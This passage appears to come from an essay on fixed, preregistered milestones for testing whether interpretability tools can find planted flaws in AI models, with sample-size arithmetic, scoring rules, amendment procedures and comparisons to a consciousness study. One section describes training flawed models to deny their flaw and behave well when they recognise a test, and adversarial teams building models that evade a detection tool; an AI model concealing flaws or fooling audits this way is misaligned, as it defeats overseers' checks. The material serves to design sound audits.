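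Demanding a perfect score fails many good tools. A tool that finds 97% of flaws has only a 41% chance of finding 29 in a row. Testers can allow some misses if they use more models. Every row in this table gives the same support for a claim of 90% reliability.

| Misses allowed | Flawed models needed | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 97% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 41% |
| 2 | 61 | 72% |
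| 5 | 103 | 91% |

This is why the imaginary milestone uses 103 flawed models. By the same arithmetic, five or fewer false alarms among 103 clean models support the claim that the false-alarm rate is below 10%. A developer screening models that are almost all clean would need a much lower limit on that rate.

### Scoring the result

Suppose the auditors find 99 of the 103 flaws with access to the internals and 85 without it. With access, they also wrongly report flaws in three clean models. The four misses and three false alarms are within the limits, and the advantage over the baseline is 14 flaws, or almost 14 percentage points.

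The judges still have to check whether luck could explain the advantage. For this, only the models on which one team succeeds and the other fails are informative. Suppose only the team with access found the flaw in 16 models, and only the other team found it in 2. If access made no difference, either team would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on each of these 18 models. The chance that the team with access would then be the one that succeeded on 16 or more is less than 0.1%, so the milestone is met.

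Before the audit, both sides would have signed something like this:

| Result of the audit | Supporters accept that | Critics accept that |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, and clearly better than the baseline | The result covers only flaws like those on the list | Access to internals makes audits better |
| Reliable, but not clearly better | The test has not shown that auditors need the internals | Auditors can reliably find such flaws |
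| Clearly better, but not reliable | Developers can't rely on a clean verdict | Access to internals helps |
| Neither | The methods of 2027 failed a test that their supporters had approved | Later methods may still pass |

Here "reliable" means within the limits for both misses and false alarms. The row for a tool that is reliable but not clearly better matters because the baseline may be almost perfect, as Google DeepMind's simple probe was, and then no tool could beat it by ten points. Supporters still could not claim that the internals were necessary, but critics could not say the audit had failed to find flaws.

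### Making it a test of the hard problems

An audit can satisfy all ten entries and still be easy. It needs extra conditions for unfamiliar flaws, concealment and more capable models if it is to test the hard problems.

The testers should use kinds of flaws that the tools' developers have never practised on, and the developers have to finish their tools before the testers select the flaws.

To test whether a tool can catch concealed flaws, the testers can train flawed models to deny the flaw and to behave well whenever they recognise a test. In a stricter version, called an adversarial evaluation, the testers give an opposing team a copy of the tool and a fixed budget, and ask the team to produce flawed models that the tool can't catch. A tool that passes has withstood a deliberate attempt to defeat it, but only by a team with that budget.

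To test whether a method works on more capable models, researchers have to commit to it before the next generation appears. Many interpretability tools need training for each new model, so the researchers can freeze the written instructions and computing budget for building the tool, rather than the tool itself, and then repeat the audit on the new model. The milestone could allow the detection rate to fall by no more than five percentage points, with enough models in each audit to measure a fall that small. This would not answer Soares's worry about a sudden jump in capabilities, because nobody can test a method on a model that doesn't exist yet.

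The testers must also score the difficult models separately. If only 13 of the 103 flawed models conceal anything, the auditors could miss 5 of those 13, find every other flaw, and stay within the overall limit of five misses. They would still have missed 38% of the flaws that matter most. A milestone about concealment therefore needs a full set of 103 models that conceal their flaws.

### Objections to fixed targets

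The strongest objection to milestones is that they may discourage discovery. Vaccaro's answer is to separate exploratory work, which produces hypotheses, from confirmatory work, which tests them. Researchers could explore freely and accept a fixed test only when they want to announce that a method is reliable. *Reproducibility* notes that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers on the whole recommend it. Milestones are a good way to check claims, but if funders paid only for work that leads to one, Ngo's fear of losing the most important discoveries would be justified.

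People also game targets, which the testers can make harder by keeping the flaws secret until the end, using each set of models only once, and publishing every attempt. Publishing every attempt matters because a tool can meet the target by luck. A tool whose true detection rate is exactly 90% doesn't deserve to pass, but it has almost a 5% chance of missing no more than 5 flaws out of 103. If ten laboratories each enter such a tool, the chance that at least one meets this part of the test is about 39%. Reporting only the winning entry would therefore mislead readers even if every number was correct.

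A milestone written a year ahead may also name a model that nobody cares about by the deadline. The imaginary milestone therefore gives a rule for choosing the model instead of naming one. Once the model is chosen, the testers should record its exact version because, as Vaccaro notes, companies sometimes change a model's behaviour without changing its name.

Planted flaws may be unrealistically easy or hard to find, and wording the milestone more carefully can't solve that. Developers could help by supplying early versions of their models that contain flaws they later found and fixed. The judges would report results on these natural flaws separately, since a tool that does well on planted flaws and badly on natural ones is probably detecting signs of the planting.

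But natural flaws of this kind are ones that somebody eventually noticed. No tester can sample flaws that nobody has found, so the 90% in the claim can only refer to flaws like those on the list. Supporters would be moving the goalposts if they passed the test and later quoted the figure for all flaws.

### Changing a milestone openly

Some changes are unavoidable. A model may disappear from the market, or the testers may discover that one of their flawed copies doesn't have its flaw. The two sides can allow for this by agreeing on a rule for amendments when they sign the milestone:

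1. Add the change as a dated note, and leave the old wording in place.
2. Publish the note before anyone collects the data that it affects.
3. Give the reason, and state who asked for the change and which results they had already seen.
4. Get the agreement of both sides, or let the judges decide if they disagree.
5. Where possible, score the result under both the old and the new wording.

Once the judges have opened the sealed record, nobody can change this milestone. Anyone with a better idea has to write a new milestone and test it on new models. This rule lets people learn from a failure but keeps them from defining it away, as in Lakatos's monster-barring.

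*Located but Not Releasable* and *Natural Ungrokking* already follow the first two parts of this rule. But in both cases the researchers keep their own records, so readers have to trust the dates. A time stamp from a third party would let readers check them.

Anthropic has made one change that mostly follows the rule. On 5 May 2026, ten days before the target date for the first phase of a project on extreme security, it moved the date to 30 September. It explained that it had given the resources to another goal, and its archive keeps both versions. The fifth part of the rule would also require the record to show that the company missed the original date.

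The consciousness study also had to change its plan. Its researchers had intended to include 50 patients with electrodes in their brains but, because of the pandemic, had only 34. They therefore kept three patients whose task performance fell slightly below the agreed minimum, and disclosed this in a list of departures from the plan.

Ferrante and colleagues also added an analysis, which they rightly labelled exploratory, after the agreed measure of synchrony had supported neither theory. Some results from the new measure matched workspace theory's prediction about connections with the prefrontal cortex. Workspace theorists can't use these results to count the original failure as a pass, but they can include the new measure in their next set of predictions.
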